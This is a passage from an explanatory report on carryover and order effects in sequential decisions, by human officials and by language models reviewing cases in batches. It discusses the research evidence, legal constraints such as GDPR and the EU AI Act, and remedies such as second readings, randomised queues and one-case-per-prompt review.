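Inserting new cases can also change the rank of old ones. In the example above, B moved from second place to third when C arrived. That is normal in a competition, but the strength of a refugee's claim should not depend on who applies later.

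The model covers caution and learning, but not fatigue or a direct reaction to the previous decision. Wang and Pananjady acknowledge that evaluators may notice they have been too generous but keep using the same scale to be fair. The algorithm would misread those scores, because they depend on earlier scores as well as the true ranks.

### Altering a score or asking for a second reading

Wang and Pananjady suggest looking at a case again when the raw and corrected rankings conflict. They do not recommend replacing officials' scores automatically, and they note that people may think it unfair if the prizes in a competition don't follow the judges' scores.

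Yes-or-no decisions also give a statistical reason to prefer a second reading. In the first section's example, a borderline applicant has a 50% chance of approval after a refusal and 42.6% after an approval. Out of 1,000 such applicants who follow an approval, officials refuse 574 instead of 500. Carryover accounts for 74 of the refusals, or about one in eight, but nobody can tell from the log which ones. Software that reversed all 574 would change nearly seven unaffected decisions for every affected one. Echterhoff and colleagues' after-the-fact adjustment, which overruled some refusals, carries the same risk.

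The law also makes automatic changes difficult. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the responsible officer must consider the evidence, although staff may sift and summarise it. If a program changes a result because of the previous case, the change is based on the order of the cases rather than the applicant's evidence.

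Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, including decisions that legislation authorises with suitable safeguards. If software changed an official's approval to a refusal and nobody reviewed the change, the restriction would probably apply, even though a human had read the file first.

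Flagging a case for a second reader is safer, but not necessarily lawful. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Flagging a case might likewise count as an automated decision if the second reader nearly always did what the flag suggested.

EU law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but the Court of Justice's *Nowak* judgment (2017) suggests that this right is a weak basis for arguing that an agency must correct a score. In that case, about a trainee accountant's exam script, the court held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, and that they could be inaccurate if they failed to record the examiner's evaluation correctly. A low mark that the examiner meant to give is probably accurate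 in this sense, even if the previous script influenced it. An ordinary appeal seems a better option, though an office-wide average would do little to prove that carryover affected a particular applicant.

An agency that ranks applicants for a limited number of places has more freedom. It could announce a correction in advance, apply it to everyone, and show each applicant the original and adjusted scores. An official could explain in the decision letter that the agency raised a score because early interviewees typically receive cautious marks. The agency would still need evidence that the correction makes its own rankings more accurate.

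For other decisions, the agency can send borderline refusals that followed an approval to a second official, who should read the files in a different order without seeing the first decisions. The agency should mix in an unlabelled random sample of borderline refusals that followed another refusal. If second readers would approve both kinds equally often, selecting refusals that followed an approval is not finding carryover, and the agency could use the readers' time better elsewhere.

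## Algorithmic advice and queues for human officials

A second reading takes place after an official has decided, and it takes up a colleague's time. Software can instead show the official a score before the decision. There is a simple argument that this would reduce carryover:

1. A statistical model scores each case from that case's own file, so the score doesn't depend on which case came before.
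2. An official who sees the score has a fixed reference point, and so has less reason to compare the case with the last one.
3. Carryover therefore shrinks.

A conventional model adds no order effects of its own, because it applies the same formula to every file. But the formula usually comes from past decisions, and officials write part of each file, so order effects can still enter the score through either. Language models that read several files together can also have order effects of their own.

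### How order gets into a score

Suppose an agency trains a model to predict whether its officials would approve an application. If past cases came in random order, whether a case followed an approval was unrelated to the applicant's nationality, income or documents. The model therefore can't link carryover from the previous decision to any of these, and carryover is mostly noise in the past decisions used as training labels. This noise makes the model less precise, but a longer record can compensate for it.

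Randomizing the order of files doesn't remove the average effect of carryover. With a carryover of −0.3, officials approve about 46.5% of the borderline files in a queue, compared with 50% if every file followed a refusal. The model will learn the lower rate but apply it equally to all borderline applicants.

A fixed order can do more damage. In a hypothetical office, officials approve 50% of borderline applications in the morning and 40% in the afternoon, regardless of nationality. The office sorts applications by surname, so officials always decide those from A to L in the morning. One country's surnames mostly fall late in the alphabet. The agency removes surnames from the training data but keeps nationality.

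| Applicants | Morning (A–L) | Afternoon (M–Z) | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From that country | 30 | 60 | 39 of 90 (43%) |
| From elsewhere | 70 | 40 | 51 of 110 (46%) |

A model trained on this record will give applicants from that country a lower score, although no official treated them differently because of their nationality. If the office removed the cause of this disparity by shuffling its queue, the model would still give these applicants lower scores until someone retrained it.

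In this example the agency can easily correct the bias by including the time of day when it trains the model, and then scoring every applicant as if the official had read the file in the morning. This works because both groups had some cases in each half of the day. It fails when the groups never appear in the same part of the queue. If a parole board always hears one prison's cases last, it can't tell from its record whether those prisoners did badly because of their prison or because of their place in the queue.

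Training a model on later outcomes instead of past decisions avoids copying officials' decisions, but order effects can still enter through officials' assessments if the model uses them as inputs. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) examines a model that predicted how long job seekers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg would stay unemployed. Its inputs included caseworkers' assessments of each person's motivation, self-confidence and application documents, recorded around the first meeting. If a caseworker rated someone's motivation lower because the previous person had been unusually keen, the model would have used that lower rating in its prediction.

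### How much a score can reduce carryover

Arni and Körtner describe a caseworker's response to a prediction as a weighted average:

*final view = λ × own view + (1 − λ) × prediction*

Here λ (lambda) is the weight that caseworkers give to their own view. It is 1 if they ignore the prediction and 0 if they adopt it.

If the views are in log-odds, the formula also shows how much a score could reduce the effect of carryover. For a file that both the model and an unbiased official would put at 50%, carryover from a previous approval lowers the official's own view to 42.6%, a loss of 7.4 percentage points. If the official gives the score half the weight, the result is 46.3%, which halves the loss. If the official gives it a tenth of the weight, the loss is still 6.7 points.

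A score therefore reduces carryover only to the extent that the official relies on it, and the model's errors affect the decision to the same extent. An official who gave the score half the weight in a decision would halve the carryover, but would also pass on about half of the gap between nationalities in the example above.

Officials may treat the score as one more piece of evidence and add it to what they already think, rather than average the two. The push of −0.3 then stays the same size. It does less harm when the score makes a doubtful case clear, but when the model also puts the case at 50%, the score adds nothing and the full 7.4-point shift remains. Advice would then help least with files that both the official and the model find doubtful, which are the ones that most need it.

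The closest experimental test of the "fixed reference point" is *Overcoming Anchoring Bias* (Haag, Stingl and colleagues, 2023), which asked 390 online participants in two experiments to estimate fair prices for six used cars. Sellers' high asking prices served as anchors, numbers that pull an estimate towards them. An AI model's verdict on whether the asking price was fair helped people estimate well despite the anchor. Explanations of which features mattered, without a verdict, did not reduce the pull.

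This gives the argument some support, but the verdict was about the anchor itself, so it gave people a reason to distrust that number. A risk score contains no information about the official's previous case, so it may do less to weaken that case's influence.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Officials who rely on a score risk *automation bias*, which means following a system's advice even when other information shows it to be wrong. A related problem is *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for both.

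Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that human consultants had, and described it as 95% accurate in both cases. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe.

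| Experiment | Participants | Let the lowest-scoring teacher go: algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | about 5% | about 8% |

The figures in the last row are calculated from the reported odds. The difference was statistically significant only in that row, and it was in the opposite direction to what automation bias would predict. The civil servants answered just after a scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government. Tax officials had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and a third of the participants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was not significant.

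These results are reassuring about blind obedience, but scores can't reduce carryover if officials ignore them. In the first experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's score chose the teacher with the lowest score 11.5% of the time. They chose the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation 11.2% of the time. The score hardly seems to have mattered, so λ in the formula above was close to 1.

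The experiments may also understate reliance on algorithmic advice in a real office. Each participant made one decision, with a clear written warning next to the score. A caseworker with forty files to finish may not look for the warning. Shuffling the order of the three teachers in the first experiment made no significant difference, but participants saw all three in one table, so this is weak evidence about a queue, where officials see cases one after another.

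Selective adherence appeared only in the second experiment. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher in 12.3% of cases when her surname was Moroccan and in 8.6% when it was Dutch. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had planned. It was no larger when the score came from the algorithm than when it came from the consultants. The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher when she had a Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the scandal, though they have no comparison group of civil servants from before it.

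Carryover could persist even where officials use scores, if they are similarly selective about which scores they accept. An official who expects a weak file after an approval may accept a low score because it confirms the expectation, but look for reasons to doubt a high one. None of the Dutch experiments tested this, because they varied expectations through a name rather than a previous case.

### Caseworkers who received predictions

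The Fribourg trial gave officials predictions over several months. It covered 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014, and the 86 caseworkers who advised them. Caseworkers recorded their own estimate of how long each person would be out of work. The system then showed them the model's prediction in a randomly chosen half of their cases. The canton wanted caseworkers to spend more effort on people at risk of long-term unemployment.

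Caseworkers who saw a prediction of short unemployment were more likely to arrange a second meeting within 30 days. They hardly changed their use of sanctions and training programmes or the number of job applications they required. The people with short predictions then left unemployment faster.

Arni and Körtner suggest that the prediction changed what supervisors could see. If the model predicts 60 days and the person is still unemployed after 120, the caseworker looks bad, and so has a reason to work hard on cases with short predictions. Arni and Körtner built this account to fit the results and did not test it separately. Another explanation is that caseworkers prefer easy cases, but in the half of cases without a prediction, they did not hold more meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly.

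This matters for carryover because officials may treat a score as a target. The argument for advice assumes that officials use a score to judge the case, but those in Fribourg seem to have used it partly to judge how others would see their work. Their own estimates changed only slightly more when they saw the prediction than when they did not.

The caseworkers may have been right not to change their minds. The model's predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. A more accurate model might have had more influence, but an agency can't assume that its model will perform as well in use as it did in development, and the Fribourg model performed worse.

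### Advice before or after the official's own judgement

An agency can show the score when the official opens the file or hold it back until the official has recorded a first judgement. Holding it back seems to protect better against automation bias, because the official has to read the file without help. But any carryover from earlier cases will already have affected that first judgement, and an official who has committed to a view may defend it.

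By contrast, the belief-adjustment model described earlier predicts that when the file and the score conflict, whichever comes last has more influence. Asking officials for a judgement before they see the score would therefore increase their reliance on it. Only an experiment that randomises when officials see the score can show which tendency is stronger.

The trials described above did not vary when the advice appeared. The Dutch participants saw the score and the written evaluation together, and the Swiss caseworkers always gave their own estimate before seeing a prediction. Haag and colleagues varied the kind of advice but not its timing.

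The claim that an algorithmic score reduces carryover in real administrative decisions is based on reasoning and on experiments with other tasks. Studies have measured carryover among asylum judges, loan officers, interviewers and inspectors, but they did not compare decisions with and without algorithmic advice. The trials of advice in the Netherlands and Switzerland did not measure carryover.

A direct test would need a shuffled queue and three groups of cases, in which officials see no score, see a score from the start, or see a score after making a first judgement. Researchers should assign each day or each official to a single group, because an official who sees scores for some cases may try to guess them for the rest. In the third group, they could compare carryover between the first judgement and the final decision on the same file.

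The drawback is the number of cases needed. By the rule of thumb in the last section, detecting a carryover of 7.4 percentage points takes about 1,400 cases. Detecting that advice has halved it takes about 11,500 in each group, since the difference is half as large and both estimates are uncertain. Assigning whole officials to groups, rather than individual cases, would raise the number further. Detecting a halving of the 3.3-point effect among asylum judges would take about 58,000 cases per group, which only a large national agency could reach.

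### Early errors and later trust

Officials also receive advice in a sequence. If a system makes several mistakes in its first week, an official may distrust it for months, and if it does well that week, the official may stop checking its advice. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw errors early underestimated the system, while those who saw correct answers early relied on it too much. Donald Honeycutt and colleagues (2020), however, found no effect of order on trust across sessions.

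In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) re-examined the question with 713 online participants. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a model had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and they had six seconds to confirm or move the box.

In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 images, and the model was right in 60% of them. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed level for the third. The order mattered only for difficult images where the model had misplaced its box. On these images, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. They had become slightly more sceptical, rightly in these cases. All three groups gave almost identical answers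 to a questionnaire about trust, so the more sceptical group may not have noticed the change.

In the second experiment, Pesenti and colleagues split the errors between two sessions and told participants that the model had been updated in between. The model was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate in the first session, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. Agreement with the model in the second session did not differ significantly between the groups. They suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update.

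Agencies shouldn't rely too heavily on this result. Participants could see whether a box contained a face, while a caseworker may wait years to learn whether a risk score was right, or never find out. When errors are hard to spot, people have less chance to correct their first impressions. The result does suggest an easy precaution, which is to tell officials clearly when a model has changed.

### The EU's rule on over-reliance

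European law treats automation bias as a design problem. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces part of the EU AI Act, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the ...", particularly when the systems provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

The rule does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postpones it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include asylum claims and public benefits. A system already in use by then is generally covered only if its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026,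 gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

Awareness of bias may not reduce it much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. In the German grant programme, telling evaluators about contrast effects did not detectably reduce them. The rule also covers only over-reliance on the system, so an official who ignores a sound score because of the previous case would not breach it.

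### When a score decides what comes next

Many systems use a score to build the worklist, even if they never display the score. The software can then affect a case by determining which official reads it and when, as well as by influencing what the official thinks of it.

In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested algorithmic case assignment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The agency's analysts prepare penalties against firms, and it must normally finish a case within nine months of notifying the firm of the charges, or close it. In 2023 the agency built an algorithm that chose and ordered cases for each analyst, based on the analyst's capacity and the expected time for each stage. The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Some analysts received the algorithm's list, while managers assigned cases to the others at their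 discretion. Separately, a random selection of cases in both groups displayed suggested completion dates.

The completion rate at the end of the year was about 5 percentage points lower for analysts with the algorithm's lists, compared with an average of 40%. Displaying suggested dates raised completion by about 4 points. Both estimates are uncertain, reaching significance only at the 10% level and only after controlling for case and analyst characteristics.

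The loss probably occurred because managers knew their staff. They gave complex cases to experienced analysts more often, and the algorithm largely ended this matching. The shortfall was concentrated in complex cases, though this result too is only weakly significant. The dates seemed to help mainly when managers had assigned the cases. Part of that gain may have come from analysts doing dated cases before undated ones, which would improve the figures for dated cases without increasing total output.

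The trial measured speed and did not test whether the order of cases swayed analysts' findings. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no clear change in fines or appeals, but they could observe these only for cases that had progressed far enough. The result suggests a risk for an agency that wants to reorder its queues to reduce carryover, because a list that separates similar files may also take the hardest ones away from the people best able to decide them.

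When an office can't reach every case, a case's place in the queue can by itself decide the outcome. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyses this mathematically for services such as housing. In a strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. Suppose the top category contains 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and the lower category contains 20 from A and 80 from B.

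| Places available | Group A served | Group B served | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 90% | 60% | 30 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 80% | 20% | 60 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 40% | 10% | 30 | 4.0 |

The ranking stays the same throughout, and nobody discriminates within a category. Scarcity alone makes a harmless ranking produce a fourfold difference. In the last two rows, the gap in percentage points halves while the ratio stays at four, so the choice of measure matters. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking the relative difference can grow without limit as places run out. An agency can reserve a share of places for each category so that none is shut out completely.

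Their analysis is about who gets served, but a ranked worklist can also affect how officials judge because, as with strict alternation, the order reveals the software's estimate. An official who knows that the list runs from the riskiest file to the safest can infer each file's rough score even if the screen hides it, so a file's place in the queue acts as advice.

The model's ordering of files can then bias the data used to retrain it. If officials are stricter late in the day and the software puts files with a low predicted chance of approval last, officials will reject those files more often than they should. When the agency retrains the model on these decisions, similar applicants get lower scores and go to the end of the list again. The agency can interrupt this cycle by placing a small random sample of files throughout the worklist, regardless of score, and recording their positions.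 Because position is independent of merit for those files, the agency can use them to measure the order effect and check what the model has learned from it.

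## Language models that review cases have order effects too

A conventional risk score comes from a formula applied to each file separately. An agency using a language model may instead put 20 or 30 files into one prompt and ask for a decision on each, which avoids repeating the instructions. The decision on one file can then depend on the others.

### How one file affects another

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If a prompt contains 25 files, the text before the twelfth decision includes all 25 files and the model's own first eleven decisions. With *x* for the whole prompt and *y* for the decisions, the probability of a set of answers is:

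*P(y₁, y₂, y₃, …) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …*

Nothing in this formula makes the third decision independent of the first two, or of the text of the other files.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested how earlier decisions and the text of other items in a batch influence a model's next decision. The models rated comments for harm or marked short student answers in batches of 25. The researchers stopped them partway through a batch, edited the text so far and checked the next decision. Replacing the earlier decisions with those from another batch changed 7–23% of the next decisions, depending on the model and task. Replacing the text of the other items changed 9–26%, and replacing both changed 9–22%. The two influences therefore overlap, and some of the separate effects may come from the mismatch between decisions and items that the edits created.

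*Position bias* is a model's tendency to favour or disfavour an item because of its place in the prompt. It matters most when a model chooses among options for a single case, such as which of ten departments should handle a letter. A model reviewing a batch can show both position bias and carryover between cases, for example if it is more likely to approve the first file and less likely to approve a file that follows an approval.

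### Thirty research proposals in 200 orders

The experiment by Li and Ding mentioned in the first section used Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three judged the proposals in the same 200 random orders, and each made 6,000 decisions. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

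Part of this gap could be the false correlation that auditors have to watch for, because no proposal can follow itself. With 30 proposals, it could account for at most 1/29, or 3.4 points. Mixing lenient and strict batches works the other way and hides some of the negative carryover. Li and Ding's statistical model allows for both:

*log-odds of acceptance = quality + β₁ × previous decision + β₂ × decision before that + β₃ × decision before that + first-place effect + batch strictness*

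The first-place effect applies only to the first proposal in a batch, and batch strictness is a random amount shared by the whole batch. The previous decision had a negative effect in all three models. GPT-5.4-mini also reacted to the decision three places back. The estimates for the other two were:

| Influence on the log-odds | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous decision was an acceptance | −0.53 | −1.06 |
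| Acceptance two places back | not in the model | −0.38 |
| Acceptance three places back | not in the model | −0.31 |
| First in the batch | −0.53 | +1.88 |

In a batch of average strictness, a proposal that Claude would accept 50% of the time after three rejections would be accepted 26% of the time if only the last of the three previous decisions was an acceptance, and 15% of the time if all three were. If the same proposal came first in the batch, Claude would accept it 87% of the time.

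Li and Ding checked the statistical model on 100 new batches. It predicted how often each kind of decision would follow another, and 34 of the 36 observed frequencies fell within its 95% prediction intervals. This is good evidence that the statistical model describes how the language models behave on these proposals, but Li and Ding do not claim that it describes what happens inside them.

The formula for the models has the same form as the one for officials, except that earlier cases affect decisions for longer and there is an added term for the batch. Gemini's carryover of −0.53 also lies between the estimates for the German grant interviews (−0.24) and the consulting firm (−0.65). The effect of coming first varies in direction in human decisions too.

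Order effects in people and in language models look similar but may have different causes. The human effects may come from a false belief about chance or from comparison with a remembered candidate, and neither has been shown in these models. The patterns also differ. Two yes votes in a row affected the German interviewers no more than one did, whereas each of the last three acceptances lowered Claude's chance of accepting the next proposal. A night's break almost removed carryover in the grant interviews, but earlier decisions remain in a model's prompt in full until somebody clears it.

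### Finding the best proposal and comparing groups

Unlike an official, a model can review the same files as often as the budget allows, with no memory of earlier reviews. A common remedy for order effects is to shuffle the batch many times, have the model review it in each order, and average the decisions on each file.

Shuffling works for finding the best file because, over many batches, it exposes every file to the same mix of positions and neighbours, and a better file is more likely to be accepted under that mix. Li and Ding prove that, for a model that reacts only to the previous decision, the best file will eventually have the highest average if its lead is not too small.

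Averages can mislead when an agency compares two *groups* of applicants, because acceptance rates do not rise in a straight line with quality. Suppose each group has two proposals:

| Group | Quality in log-odds | Chance of acceptance | Average quality | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 and +1 | 4.7% and 73.1% | −1 | 38.9% |
| B | −1 and −1 | 26.9% and 26.9% | −1 | 26.9% |

The two groups' proposals have the same average quality, but group A's are accepted 12 percentage points more often (38.9% versus 26.9%) because they vary more in quality. More runs will measure these rates more precisely but won't close the gap. A statistical test that attributes the gap to a difference in average quality will therefore give stronger support to the wrong conclusion as runs are added.

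Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality and very different spreads. The test on averages wrongly found a difference 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% of the time with 150. Comparing the qualities estimated by the statistical model kept the error rate at about 5%.

This problem can arise without order effects, as it does in the example above. If the agency wants to know which group's proposals the model accepts more often, comparing 38.9% with 26.9% gives the right answer. The comparison is an error only if the agency uses it to compare the groups' average quality on the log-odds scale.

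Li and Ding also used both methods to compare two statistical techniques for finding related terms in research papers. In an earlier comparison, people had preferred the results of one technique. Over 160 batches, simple averages matched that preference for GPT-5.4-mini, were inconclusive for Claude and significantly favoured the other technique for Gemini. The statistical model matched it for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude and was inconclusive for Gemini. The human preference is not a fully independent standard, because it comes from a 2020 paper in which Li and other co-authors introduced the preferred technique.

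### A balanced set of orders

Random shuffling balances places and neighbours only in the long run. A *Williams design* balances them exactly within a small set of batches. For four files, it can look like this:

| Batch | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every file appears once in each position and directly follows every other file once. For example, B directly follows A in batch 1, and A directly follows B in batch 3. If C is an excellent file that usually makes the next decision stricter, A, B and D are each exposed to that effect once.

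The design takes no more computation than the same number of random batches, but its benefit is modest. In Li and Ding's simulations with six files and Claude's estimated order effects, it raised the chance of picking the best file by 1.2 percentage points with six batches and 3.1 points with 18. It made no detectable difference with Gemini's estimated order effects. Gemini's first-place effect happens to equal the effect of an earlier acceptance, so a file's place in the batch already made little difference.

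A Williams design exists for any even number of files, but a complete set needs as many batches as files, so 30 applications would need 30 batches and 900 decisions. Carryover also remains within each batch, and the design does not correct the comparison of groups.

### How many decisions change

*AMEL* tested conversations in which a model judges one item after another. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about computer code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% yes, 90% no or evenly split. In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's most common answer after earlier questions differed from its most common answer in a fresh conversation. Some of these changes would have happened by chance. The average shift was larger for items on which the model had given inconsistent answers in fresh conversations.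 The effect was about as large after 5 earlier answers as after 50.

The direction of the shift is unclear. *AMEL* describes a pull of about five percentage points towards "no", but its formula implies the opposite. The score for a mostly negative history is the share of "no" answers after it minus the share in a fresh conversation. The average was −0.11, which means fewer "no" answers. The formula fits the paper's most extreme examples, in which GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five comments in every fresh conversation but accepted all five every time after a run of mostly rejections. If the formula is right, "yes" answers rose by about 11 points after mostly negative histories and by 5 points after mostly positive ones. The difference would be negative carryover of about the same size as Gemini's.

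In the interleaving experiment mentioned earlier, three small models judged 21 items in one conversation, so their own answers formed the history. The balanced order prevented significant drift, but the average score still differed from the fresh baseline by about 12 points. In the fixed order, the good items came first and the bad ones last, so "no" answers would have increased even without an order effect, as *AMEL* acknowledges. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item.

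Batching can also change how many cases a model approves. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models decide which studies were relevant to five research reviews, first one at a time and then in batches of 20. Batching changed 6–27% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1–14% of GPT-5-mini's. In the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of studies were relevant, batching raised the share of studies Llama included by 4 to 11 percentage points. In the one review where about half were relevant, it lowered that share by 25 points.

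This could be because the models tend towards a middling acceptance rate in every batch. Only one review had a high share of relevant studies, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds more widely, a model that reviews routine renewals in batches might refuse some that it would approve individually. Telling the models the true share of relevant studies did not reliably correct the effect.

A check of overall accuracy can miss these effects. When Xie and Alanwar put the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25, five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) changed 11–22% of their decisions on harm and student answers. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items' labels, changed at most 8%. Yet the models' rankings matched human labels about as well when they judged items in batches as when they judged them one at a time, because many errors that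 disappeared in one batch were replaced by errors on other items. On an easier task, star ratings for reviews, a new batch changed only 3–4% of decisions.

*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) found the same problem in models that score several documents in one prompt. Five specially trained models were almost equally good at ranking, but when the documents came in a different order, the sets that passed a score threshold overlapped by only 66–84%. No change to the prompt solved this. Further training reduced the problem by penalising a model for scoring the same document differently in different orders.

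### Options for a single case

In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) studied position bias in *decision models*, which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Software developers use these models for tasks such as routing documents. Liu and colleagues tested ten, including OpenAI's Decisions API and eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. On a set of hard knowledge questions, the models' worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested, was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than their average accuracy.

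The loss grew with the number of options. OpenAI's system kept 98% of its average accuracy with four options and 44% with 151. The researchers tested as many orders as there were options, so the system had 151 chances to fail a question with 151 options, which explains part of the drop. The share of answers that differ between two orders is easier to interpret. For six of the released models, all with fewer than 5 billion parameters, that share averaged between 6% and 33%.

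Liu and colleagues then applied eight remedies to one small model. The table shows the results on three datasets unlike its training data.

| Remedy | Average accuracy | Worst-case loss, in points | Work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 12.4 | one pass |
| Subtract the model's general preference for each position | 59.6% | 14.1 | one pass |
| Rescale the model's confidence at each position | 59.6% | 12.5 | one pass |
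| Train on reshuffled options (two rounds) | 58.7% | 11.8 | one pass |
| Average over eight random orders | 60.5% | 4.4 | eight passes |
| Average over every rotation of one order | 60.5% | 5.0 | one pass per option |
| Make a shortlist, then average over its rotations | 60.3% | 0 | 14–32 times the tokens |
| Process each option separately from the question | 48.8% | 0 | same tokens, but slower |
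| Process the options in parallel | 59.0% | 0 | one pass |

Correcting for position did little. A correction that is the same for every question can only remove a general preference, such as one for the first option, but most of the order effect seems to have varied from question to question.

The last remedy, *tree attention*, changes which parts of the text can influence each other. The model processes each option using only the question and that option. Every option also gets the same position number, so none comes first. The model then compares the processed options in a final step. Reordering the list therefore can't change the answer.

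Liu and colleagues also added tree attention to a finished model without retraining it, and average accuracy across all seven datasets fell by 1.1 points. Either version requires access to the model's internal workings, so an agency that rents a model from a commercial provider usually can't make the change itself.

### Whether stronger models differ

Position bias is much smaller in larger models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with the correct answer placed at A, B, C and D in turn. Averaged over four English prompting methods, the gap between the best and worst position was 20.7 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 4.4 points for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no position bias when it reasoned at length before answering.

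Large models can still have order effects. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese with the same prompting method, which matters for an agency that handles foreign documents. Reasoning does not always reduce the bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to explain their reasoning before choosing. Position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one.

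The evidence that stronger models show less carryover is weaker. In *AMEL*, GPT-5.2's average shift, measured in standard deviations, was about half of GPT-4.1 Nano's, but Claude Opus 4.6 was only slightly less affected than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6–15% of their decisions between Xie and Alanwar's batches, fewer than the smaller models did. Within one model family, however, reviewing items in batches instead of singly changed 12% of the 14-billion-parameter model's decisions and 17% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. Li and Ding tested only fast, cheaper models. None of these carryover studies covers the strongest models available in late 2026, so an agency would have to measure carryover in the model it plans to use.

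### A fresh prompt for each case

The simplest remedy is to give the model one case at a time and start a new conversation for each. This removes carryover between cases, because no other case or decision is in the text the model receives. The same rule should apply when an official uses a chat assistant to summarise or assess files, since earlier cases in a long conversation can affect later answers.

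Majority voting over several orders or batches is a poor substitute for judging each item alone. Xie and Alanwar had models judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority decision. More than half of the disagreement between batches remained, partly because the same items still shared a prompt. Even a majority over 15 separate random batches differed from the decision on the item alone in 8–18% of cases.

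A model's decision on an item reviewed alone is not necessarily correct. Among items where that decision differed from the majority decision over 15 batches, the majority agreed with the human label more often in four of ten combinations of model and task. Batches can also give a model a shared standard for comparing items. Xie and Alanwar's four larger models ranked harmful comments slightly better in batches, because they gave many comments the same rating when rating them one at a time.

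A model that reviews each case separately can't compare it with the others in the batch. This matters most when applicants compete for limited places. A claim that has to meet a fixed legal test doesn't need that comparison. For competitions, an agency can provide a common standard by putting the same written criteria and the same few example files in every prompt. The examples may still influence the decisions, but they will be the same for every applicant.

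The other cost is repeating the instructions, though many providers charge less for text that they have stored from an earlier prompt. Xie and Alanwar compare the costs with a simple formula, which leaves out the model's answers and the initial cost of storing the text. With *S* tokens of instructions, *L* tokens per file, *k* files in a batch and stored text at a tenth of the normal price:

*one file per prompt: 0.1 × S + L*

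*batch without stored instructions: S/k + L*

Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens and a batch holds 25 files. For short forms of 500 tokens, each file costs the equivalent of 1,000 tokens in a separate prompt and 700 in a batch, so separate prompts are 43% more expensive. For asylum files of 20,000 tokens, the figures are 20,500 and 20,200, a difference of 1.5%. Batching therefore saves the smallest percentage on long files, which take officials the most time.

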